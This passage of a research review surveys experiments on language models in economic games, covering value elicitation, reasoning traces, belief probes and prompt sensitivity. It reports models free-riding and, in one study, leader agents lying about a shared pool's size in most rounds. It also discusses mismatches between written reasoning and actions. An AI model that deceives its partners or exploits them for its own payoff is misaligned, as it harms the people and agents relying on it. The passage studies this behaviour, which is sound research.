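| Altruism (w) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (w) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Equality | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The models separated the extremes much better than the levels in between. In the games, profiles meant to give money a weight of one third or one half produced almost the same average. A high correlation can hide this because the many extreme targets spread the data widely.

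Some of the imprecision may come from the prompts. One profile was meant to weigh payoffs and the environment equally, but its prompt instructed the model to give the environment "particularly strong consideration". The profiles with no environmental weight mostly left the environment out instead of including a statement that it didn't matter. That could explain why a profile with all its weight on money scored only 0.63 on money in elicitation, where the models favoured the environment by default. The same omission had little effect in the games, where the models showed little of that preference.

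The largest failure occurred when the model was told to care only about the environment. Its average environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but 0.42 in the commons. Following the instruction perfectly would give a weight of 1 in all three. One possible reason is that regrowth can fully replace a modest harvest when the stock is high. Such a harvest does no environmental harm, so the model has no reason to avoid it and may choose by payoff instead. An experimenter could check this by re-estimating the weight from only those scenarios where every extra unit harvested leaves a smaller stock.

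The departures from the targets were at least partly systematic. The researchers fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. Letting the preference weights differ from their targets gave better predictions than fixing them there and adjusting only the behavioural terms, in every game and on all six measures of accuracy. Fitting only the preferences, without the behavioural terms, also made the predictions worse.

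### Predicting one game from another

If an estimate describes what a model values, it should help predict the model's choices in a game it hasn't yet played. Abels and colleagues fitted each profile in one game and predicted its choices in the other two without further adjustment. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that always used the best action for the assigned values.

The transferred estimates usually predicted the model's choice at least as accurately as the benchmark did. They were less accurate when predicting Qwen's play in the commons, and when predicting Muse's play in the public goods game from its play in the commons. For all three models, estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the dilemma resembles both games. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods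 game, and can prevent a shared loss, as restraint can in the commons.

This is encouraging for anyone who can observe an agent's choices but not its instructions. But the transfer used both the preference weights and the behavioural terms, so a habit such as repeating the last action may account for some of the success. The benchmark was also easy to beat on measures that score probabilities, because it assigned almost no probability to any action except the best one. Predictions of payoffs and environmental results were less reliable, and every transfer from the commons to the public goods game predicted them less accurately than the benchmark did.

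### What the estimates leave out

Abels and colleagues tested only short games with known, scripted partners. They used one description of each game and one wording of each profile, so their results may depend on the wording. They also acknowledge that fitting preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

Their utility function has no term for reciprocity, which limits what it can show about betrayal. The reciprocal player described earlier has a w of 0.4 or 0, depending on how the partner has behaved. Fitting a single w to that player's choices with a mixture of partners could give a value in between, which wouldn't describe how the player treats either kind of partner. Fitting w separately for cooperative and uncooperative partners would be a simple first check. If the partner's rule were unknown, the fitted model would also need a term for the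 player's expectations.

### Do models act on the beliefs they state?

Asking a model what it expects helps only if the model acts on its answer. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues tested whether models do so, using Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 in the trust game.

Their first test concerned beliefs about kinds of people. A model ranked the levels of a trait, such as four age groups, by how trusting it expected each group to be. It then played 50 personas as senders, and the researchers compared its ranking with the average amount each group sent. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders matched, and −1 means they were reversed. The table gives the median correlation over nine traits.

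| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank by trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Predict the dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Knowing the rules didn't make the stated beliefs more reliable overall. These correlations are crude, though, because a trait with three levels can produce only four different values. All three models correctly ranked people by openness to experience, but when they predicted dollar amounts, they overestimated by about 55 percentage points the share of variation that openness explained.

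The researchers then put a model's own stated beliefs into its prompt before it played. The correlation between those beliefs and the model's behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When they supplied a slightly altered ranking instead, behaviour matched it poorly, with correlations of 0.30 for the larger Llama, −0.14 for the smaller one and 0.08 for Gemma. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a model will use a belief assigned in its prompt.

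In the second test, models had to forecast their own transfers over six rounds. The receiver followed a known script, returning at most $1, $3 or $5 each round. For most combinations of model and receiver, the forecasts became less accurate in later rounds.

One published forecast shows how easily such transfers could mislead an experimenter about values. The persona expected to send $3 in each of the first four rounds to a receiver who returns at most $3, which would only break even. Sending $1 would bring back $3, a gain of $2, and each extra dollar would cost the sender a dollar and give the receiver three. A sender with w below 1/4 should therefore send $1, and one with w above 1/4 should send all $10. Sending $3 makes sense only if w is exactly 1/4, so a mistake about the payoffs is a more likely explanation than moderate generosity.

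Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs in its internal activations instead of asking about them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used recordings from three models, taken as they chose their next move after up to 30 rounds of simulated play, to study how they represented an opponent's strategy. It reports gaps between what models observe and what they believe, and between what they believe and how they act. A model may therefore understand the record of past rounds, which Fontana and colleagues checked, without drawing the right conclusion about its partner. If it keeps sending money to a partner who never repays, the experimenter should also check that it expects more betrayals before calling it generous.

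## Reading the model's reasoning alongside its choices

Most of the models in these tests write something before they choose, and the text often states a goal and a prediction. An experimenter who wants to use this text as evidence needs to know whether writing it changes the choice and whether it explains the choice. Writing first might make a model more selfish, even though the text leaves out what caused the change. The text might also describe the model's reasons accurately, even though the model would have made the same move without writing.

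### The same games with and without reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps 100 points or puts them all in a pool, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among the four. A contributor gets back 50 of its 100 points, and each of the other players gains 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it first had to write 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop already appeared when it wrote five or six steps.

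In another version, the researchers showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again. Cooperation fell by 57.7 percent. This is weaker evidence because nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so a model that tends to change its answer whenever someone asks it to think again would also contribute less. A useful control would be a game in which the model normally defects, to see whether reflection makes it more cooperative.

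Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, with 100 trials per game. The table shows how many trials ended in cooperation.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |
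| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 100 and 0 | 64 and 0 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every comparison. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in training as well as in their use of reasoning, as do the models in the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The Claude and Qwen rows isolate the effect of reasoning better because each compares one model with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while Claude hardly changed.

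Reasoning also did not turn the models into simple payoff maximizers. In a dictator game, where a selfish player gives nothing, o1 gave away 42 percent of its points on average. It cooperated in only 16 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, even though its partner would have received double what it gave. No single altruism weight w explains both results, since giving is right when w is above 1/2 in the dictator game but only needs w above 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma. A preference for equal payoffs, combined with an expectation that the partner will defect, might explain them. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either dilemma. But in all 100 trials of another game, it gave up 6 points to deduct 30 from a stranger who had taken points from someone else, which a player who cared only about its own points would have little reason to do.

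### Free-riding in repeated groups

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained an average of 3,932 points out of a possible 4,000, while all-o1 groups gained 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but its presence lowered the group's total earnings. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent.

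*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game that also let players punish and reward one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. Members of one group also received 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent this way either added one token to another member's payoff or removed three. The table counts a decision as free-riding if the model contributed five tokens or fewer.

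| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model. But within o3-mini, the average contribution rose with the reasoning setting. This is a reason to doubt that more reasoning generally lowers contributions, but the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, so it isn't evidence that more reasoning generally raises them.

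GPT-4o classified the models' stated reasons. Cooperative arguments were 63 percentage points more common in groups where cooperation grew than in groups where it collapsed, and appeals to the Nash equilibrium were 32 points more common where it collapsed. The pattern of collapse came from o1-mini, so these figures compare models and can't show that the arguments caused the behaviour.

One trace suggests that some of the cooperation may come from a mistake about payoffs. Llama wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But in a group of seven, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so contributing lowers Llama's payoff unless other members reward it. If models without long reasoning often make this mistake, longer reasoning could reduce cooperation simply by correcting it.

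### A selfish motive or a selfish reading of the task

Neither set of prompts gave the models a goal. Li and Shirado told the models that everything beyond the rules, including future interaction, was uncertain. In one five-step trace, GPT-4o began by clarifying its objective and ended by making sure it served its own interest. Perhaps reasoning makes a model more selfish, or perhaps it makes the model choose an objective, and in a game about points the model usually chooses its own total.

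Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback leads models to give quick, generous answers, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues made the selfish objective explicit by telling every model to maximize its total points. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Li and Shirado's, divided by 100. The five newer models defected almost every time in all four one-shot dilemmas. They included Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and with reasoning off, so reasoning made little difference once the goal was explicit. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, compared with 95 percent in Li and Shirado's version of the prisoner's dilemma. The stated goal may explain some of that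 gap, but CoopEval also used neutral labels for the moves and told GPT-4o to reason step by step.

Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 percent corresponds to everyone defecting and 100 percent to everyone cooperating.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record that extends to the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
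| New partner each round, with the partner's own record | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
| A mediator who can choose moves for the players | 70% |
| A contract that attaches payments to moves | 80% |

Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma pay the other player 2 points. Defecting now earns 1 point and cooperating earns 2, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should cooperate. A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating for both players if both delegate their decision to it, and defecting for a player who delegates alone.

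GPT-5.2 checked the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common under these arrangements were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. The same kind of reasoning led to defection in a single round and to cooperation under a contract. This supports the view that reasoning helps a model pursue whatever objective it has adopted, which is often its own payoff. Because CoopEval's prompt required that objective, it can't show how often models would adopt it unprompted.

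Selfishness doesn't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents to maximize the group's revenue in a game where each needed information that the others held. An agent lost nothing by sending information, so neither a selfish goal nor a shared one gave it a reason to withhold any. Yet OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent of the tasks possible with perfect cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent. o3 reached 95 percent when the researchers automated the replies, so that it only had to request information and submit its work, but only 15 percent when they automated the requests and left it to decide what to send.

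Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini understood the game but failed to cooperate. That conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini. In ordinary runs o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests, but its score fell from 50 to 17 percent with automated requests, so it may have struggled with the number of requests.

An experimenter could test whether reasoning itself makes models selfish by switching it on and off in one model under different assigned values. The table gives the predictions for contributions in Li and Shirado's public goods game.

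| Instruction | If reasoning makes models selfish | If reasoning helps models pursue their objective |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | Contributions fall | They fall if the model assumes a selfish goal |
| Own payoff only | Contributions fall | Contributions fall |
| Largest total | Contributions fall | Contributions rise or stay high |

Only the instruction to seek the largest total separates the two explanations. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning usually lowered cooperation under long memory, but that result can't separate them because the prompt asked models to maximize their own long-run payoff. The experiment needs a model, such as DeepSeek-V3, that doesn't already contribute almost every time, or contributions will have no room to rise.

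### Coding the motive in a trace

Whether or not reasoning changes the choice, experimenters need to know what they can learn from the text. The simplest method is to have people read the traces and label the motive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* did this for a game in which four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The pool regrows and can collapse like GovSim's lake, and ordinary agents can take up to $30 each.

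In the unequal versions, one agent moves last and sees what the others took. A "boss" has the same $30 limit as everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that remains. In the harshest version, the king also announces the size of the pool and can lie about it. Across eleven models, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds was 35 percent lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 73 percent lower with a king and 87 percent lower with a king who could lie. In six of those models, kings who could lie misreported the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds.

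Two people labelled 360 traces from those six models as prosocial or individualistic. The sample had ten traces for each combination of model, unequal game and role. The coders agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the share of traces they labelled prosocial for three of the models.

| Model and role | Boss | King | King who can lie |
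|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, subordinate | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, leader | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| o3, subordinate | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| o3, leader | 83% | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5, subordinate | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5, leader | 80% | 25% | 0% |

The paper concludes that subordinates reasoned more prosocially than leaders, but with o3, leaders reasoned more prosocially than subordinates in two of the three games. Each percentage is based on about ten traces, so a single trace can change it by about ten points. The drop in prosocial reasoning among leaders who could lie is large enough to take more seriously, and it also appeared with Llama 3.3 70B, where the figure fell from 57 percent to zero.

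Coders who agree closely have applied the labels in the same way, but the labels may still miss the model's motive. In round 11 of the king game, GPT-4o typically took about $15 as king and wrote about keeping the pool stable. In round 12 it took about $75 and explained that sustainability no longer mattered because this was the final month.

Each $3 the king takes in the final round raises its own payoff by 25 cents and lowers the other three agents' combined payoff by $2.25. A king that gave their combined payoff more than one-ninth as much weight as its own would have taken nothing. The king therefore probably held back in earlier rounds for the sake of its own future income, although a coder could easily label talk of sustainability as prosocial. Coders should record whose payoffs the model considers in its reasoning, and the sample should include rounds that the model knows are the last.

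A model's stated reasoning can also conflict with its choice within a single round. Some Llama kings wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and then took $60. Knowing the right answer didn't guarantee restraint either. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable harvest in all 50 test questions, but as king it took an average of $72.60 in the first round, enough to end the game almost at once. It usually cited its own payoff in its traces, so its reasoning and action agreed.

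Coders should not know what the model did when they code its reasoning. In CoopEval, the prompt for the GPT-5.2 judge included the model's move and its score. A judge that has just read "defect" may find selfishness in an ambiguous trace, which would make reasoning and behaviour seem more closely connected than they are. Removing the final decision from the text before coding would reduce this problem.

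### Interrupting the reasoning

A finished reasoning trace doesn't show when the model settled on its move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) investigated this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* by interrupting the reasoning after every sentence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized open model, played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. It played 50 games against each of five scripted partners: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, one that moved at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt included the last ten rounds, a 70 percent chance of another round, and the question of which action would best serve the model's long-run interest.

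At each interruption, the researchers asked the model two multiple-choice questions about what kind of partner it had and whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the rest of the trace changed. This deletion test can identify sentences that later reasoning depends on, but a sentence can affect later wording without changing the final move.

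In one game against the partner that always cooperated, the model's belief began to rise at about the eleventh sentence, when the model identified the pattern in the record. The belief settled around the thirty-fourth sentence, and the model switched to defection within about five more sentences. Across all the games, changes in belief predicted later changes in the intended action better than the reverse. The belief about a constant defector typically settled 29 percent of the way through the trace, and the belief about tit-for-tat at 88 percent. The intended action settled at about 98 percent.

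So belief tends to come before action, and the model doesn't seem to have chosen at the start and spent the rest of the trace defending its choice. The order alone doesn't prove that the belief causes the action, since a model that habitually discusses its partner before its payoffs would produce the same order. The interruptions may also create some of the beliefs they measure, because a multiple-choice question can suggest a strategy that the model hadn't considered.

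In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about its partner, it had held the right one earlier. In one example, the model was confident by about the fiftieth sentence that its partner was playing tit-for-tat. It then reread an old defection, changed its mind and moved towards defecting. An experimenter who read only the conclusion would miss that the model had already found the right answer.

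The figure would be easier to interpret, however, if we knew how often the model held a wrong belief earlier in rounds that ended with a correct one. Even before any reasoning, the model identified tit-for-tat correctly in 49 percent of rounds, and its belief often swung back and forth, so it was likely to reach the right answer at some point. Some of the final errors were also reasonable, because tit-for-tat and constant defection produce the same visible record after ten rounds of mutual defection.

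The next table shows how reasoning changed the model's chance of defecting.

| Partner | Best move for a selfish player | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
| Random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 29% | 65% |

With tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout yields an expected 10 points and defecting throughout about 7.3, so reasoning made the model worse at pursuing its own interest there. Reasoning may simply have pushed the model towards defection, which was the best reply to the other three partners. Beliefs still mattered, because the model usually cooperated in the tit-for-tat rounds where it identified its partner correctly. In tests of assigned values, a defection after apparently selfish reasoning may therefore come from a mistaken belief about the partner, when a correct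 belief would have led the same selfish player to cooperate.

### Ideas that never reach the page

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method called the Jacobian lens to look for ideas in the model's activations. The lens estimates how the activations at each layer would affect the model's later output and lists the words they make more likely. In round 17 of one tit-for-tat game, "exploit" appeared in this list 605 tokens (words or word fragments) before the model wrote it.

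Other ideas often appeared in the activations but not in the trace. In 74 percent of the rounds where the lens found words such as "exploit" and "exploited", the model wrote none of them. The figure was 97 percent for a group that included "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", but only 2 percent for words about reciprocity. Searching the written text for fear of betrayal could therefore miss a concept that was active inside the model.

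But "exploit" might refer to a danger or an opportunity. These words were most common with the random partner and the constant cooperator, and least common with the constant defector. That pattern fits a search for partners to exploit at least as well as it fits a fear of being cheated. The researchers also recorded the top 20 candidates at every position in a long trace, so a word had many chances to appear. Testing whether an unwritten idea affects the decision would require suppressing it in the activations and checking whether the move changes, which Tirapongprasert and colleagues propose as a next step.

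Trace coding needs only the text. Interruption can work with any model that lets the experimenter cut off a trace and ask a question, but reading activations requires an open model.

### Comparing value, belief and action

In the opening example, a model told to seek the largest total has sent $5, its partner has kept all $15, and each player now has another $10. An experimenter could compare the model's reasoning with its next move as follows.

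1. **Work out the predictions.** List the move that each value requires at each expected return, as in the earlier table of trust game senders. Here the assigned value requires sending, whatever the model expects back.
2. **Measure the belief separately.** Show another copy of the model the same record and ask what it expects back. Asking during the main run could change the choice.
3. **Code the stated value.** Remove the final decision from the trace and give the rest to coders who don't know which value the model was assigned. They should record whose payoffs the trace counts and what return it predicts.
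4. **Compare them.** Work out which move follows from the stated value and the belief, then check it against both the actual move and the move that the assigned value requires. If the trace and the other copy give different forecasts, do this for each, since models don't always act on the beliefs they state.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** A new assigned value should change the stated value. A new betrayal should change the forecast but leave the stated value alone.

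The reasoning and the action can each fit the assigned value or not, which gives four possible results.

| Reasoning fits | Action fits | Example after the betrayal | What the experimenter can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Each dollar gives my partner three." It sends $10. | The run is consistent with value-conditioned reasoning. |
| Yes | No | "Our payoffs count equally." It keeps the money. | The model can express the value but didn't act on it here. |
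| No | Yes | "Sending may win back a partner who will repay me." It sends $10. | The model made the right move for a different stated reason. |
| No | No | "I must protect my own money." It keeps the money. | The model didn't follow the assigned value, though its reasoning and action may fit each other. |

When a model's reasoning fits its assigned value but its action doesn't, the model may have made an arithmetic mistake, or the reasoning it wrote may have had little influence on its choice. Similarly, Sun and Zhang's steered model sounded more forgiving while it sent less money. Such a mismatch isn't enough to show deception. When only the action fits, the experimenter shouldn't attribute it to the assigned value, because the model may act differently once cooperation no longer benefits it.

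Frequent agreement between a model's reasoning and its choices can also mislead. If a model sends money in 90 percent of runs and gives a prosocial reason in 90 percent, the two would agree in 82 percent of runs even if they were unrelated. Researchers can learn more by holding the instruction and the record fixed and checking whether the model keeps its money in the same runs where its reasoning is selfish.

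A stronger test is to edit the trace by replacing the sentence that states the value with its opposite, then let the model continue. If the move changes, the model is at least responding to the edited text, though it may be treating the new sentence as an instruction. If the model makes the same move every time, the original sentence probably didn't determine it.

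## Checking for false readings

A model can state its assigned value and make the move that value requires without acting on that value. It might make the same move in every game, copy a number from the prompt, or repeat what people did in a famous experiment. Experimenters can catch most of these false readings by changing something that should or shouldn't affect the model's choice and seeing whether the choice changes.

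### Moves that ignore the payoffs

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, looked for fixed habits in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

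If everyone pays that share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 36 at p = 0.1 and 4 at p = 0.9. Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2. When p is 0, paying destroys money and benefits nobody, so no altruism weight w can justify it.

For each of five models, six copies played ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. The main prompt gave no goal. Another version used plainer wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered to it. The table shows the average total each player paid.

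| Model | No goal, no risk | No goal, 10% and 90% risk combined | Own cash, no risk | Own cash, 10% risk | Own cash, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

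Without a stated goal, four of the five models paid about as much when there was no risk as when there was. The plainer wording alone changed little. With the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk but still paid a full share at 10 percent risk, which only a very cautious player would do. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the full share at high risk. Huynh and colleagues didn't test a group goal, so it is unclear whether any clear goal would have reduced the pointless payments or only a selfish one.

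When asked in separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT could usually identify which plan paid more. Their answers changed as the risk changed, but their payments stayed the same. As with elicited preferences, their answers didn't predict their play.

Such habits are hard to see in games among copies of one model. Six Gemini copies each contributed 2 units a round and reached the target in every game. Six players who weighed the risk could do the same whenever p was above 1/2, so success at high risk doesn't show whether the copies weighed the risk or followed a habit. The success rate also doesn't measure how much players contributed beyond what was needed. Grok's groups always reached the target too, but each player kept an average of 5 units, compared with 20 for Gemini.

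Games among copies that all play the same way also don't test how their strategy works alongside a different one. Qwen typically contributed 2 units in each of nine rounds and nothing in the last. When Huynh and colleagues put one Qwen player in a group with five Gemini players, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Tests with scripted partners were more informative. When five partners paid 4 units every round, the group met its target by the end of round 6 at the latest. After the target was met, Grok paid an average of 16.2 units and Qwen paid 8.1. No belief about the partners could justify those payments, but some may be arithmetic errors because the prompt didn't show the running total.

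A similar check compares the dictator game with the ultimatum game, where the other player may refuse a low offer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game. The other five were not necessarily following a habit, since a model that already gives half in the dictator game has no need to raise its offer.

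### Answers supplied by the prompt

Prompts sometimes contain a number, such as a pre-filled choice. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested how this affects seven models in the 30-token commons game and in a threshold public goods game, where four players contribute up to 30 tokens each and lose their contributions if the total is below 60. The prompt stated a pre-filled choice, followed by one of four sentences. The table shows how many percentage points the suggestion added to the probability of choosing that number.

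| Sentence after the pre-filled number | Commons | Threshold public good |
|---|---|---|
| It is pre-selected, but you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| It is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| It is shown by default, and you can select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests it, and you choose | 70 | 32 |

One suggestion was to take 26 tokens from the commons, which is neither the selfish equilibrium nor the best amount for the group. GPT-5.4's probability of taking 26 was 27 percent after the first sentence and 88 percent after the second. Llama 3.3 almost never took 26. But when the suggestion was 18, the selfish equilibrium, its probability of taking 18 was at least 99 percent after three of the sentences and zero after the other.

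A model that resists suggestions in one game may not resist them in another. GPT-5.4 followed many suggestions in the commons game and almost none in the threshold game, while Llama did the opposite. In all these tests, the models answered immediately, without written reasoning. Written reasoning might weaken or strengthen the effect.

The simplest check is to remove every suggested number from the prompt, including those in sample replies. If the format requires an example, the experimenter can rerun the game with a different number and see whether the model's choices shift toward it. Hints in the wording can also lower a model's payments. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 units to 34.7.

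### Order and labels

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open models in five games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two moves lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. (Reversing the options on the SVO slider shifted models' scores too.)

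Presenting the same information in a different form produced a statistically significant change in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, for example by adding moral language or asking for step-by-step reasoning, did so in 56 of 111. The experimenter can't tell in advance which model will be sensitive to which change.

The names of the moves can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on a prisoner's dilemma, varying the move names, payoff numbers and task description. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated at or near 100 percent of the time, even with different payoff numbers or a neutral task description. When the moves were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two. If a model cooperates only when the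 move is called "Cooperate", its choices are weak evidence of how it values its partner's payoff.

### Misunderstood and memorised games

A model that misunderstands the game can look selfish, generous or forgiving by accident. Comprehension tests such as the one Fontana and colleagues used catch some of these failures, but their questions can be too easy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studied simulated races to develop AI, found that Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules 97.4 percent of the time and looked up single-round payoffs perfectly, but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7 percent of the time. A model that gets expected payoffs wrong can't reliably use them to act on an assigned value.

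Models can also lose track of past rounds. *Indirect tipping* (2026) offers reusable questions about the rules, past moves and running totals. Its Llama model correctly counted a player's past choices 68 percent of the time, and its Qwen model 76 percent. A test involving betrayal should include this counting question.

A model may also know a game too well and repeat what it has read about it, because textbooks and papers describe the standard dilemmas at length. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the game's name and any mention of prison to prevent this, but a model may still recognize the game from its moves or payoffs.

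*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* gives direct evidence that models rely on memorised games. An 8-billion-parameter model cooperated 2 percent of the time in the named prisoner's dilemma, but 100 percent of the time when given identical payoffs as a neutral task. Its near-constant defection depended on recognising the game, though an experimenter might easily have mistaken it for selfish calculation.

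Bin Tareaf checked for memorised play by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous. In the changed ultimatum game, refusing an offer earned the responder 40 points instead of nothing, so a selfish responder should refuse any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, set its minimum acceptable offer correctly, and it was also the only one trained to reason.

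Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37. Its limit was close to the one researchers usually report for people, about a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have yielded 40. Bin Tareaf treats this as a failure to respond to the situation, but a model maximizing the combined total would also accept every offer, because the offers divided 100 points and refusing yielded only 40. Distinguishing these two explanations would require another game.

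Bin Tareaf found clearer evidence in a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs changed so that cooperating was always the better move for a selfish player. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of the final rounds. It seems to have learned that players defect at the end and done the same without accounting for the changed payoffs.

Asking a model whether it recognizes the game is a poor substitute for such tests, because in the same experiments a model's ability to name the game didn't predict how it played.

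### Language and stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the best move unchanged for any value of w. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this as a test in 10,000 ten-round games. Pairs of copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma in which each tried to minimize its penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers scaled these penalties using ten different multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000.

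Each prompt also assigned a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. Its last two columns show how many percentage points higher cooperation was with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one. At tiny stakes, no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, tiny stakes | Persona effect, larger stakes |
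|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

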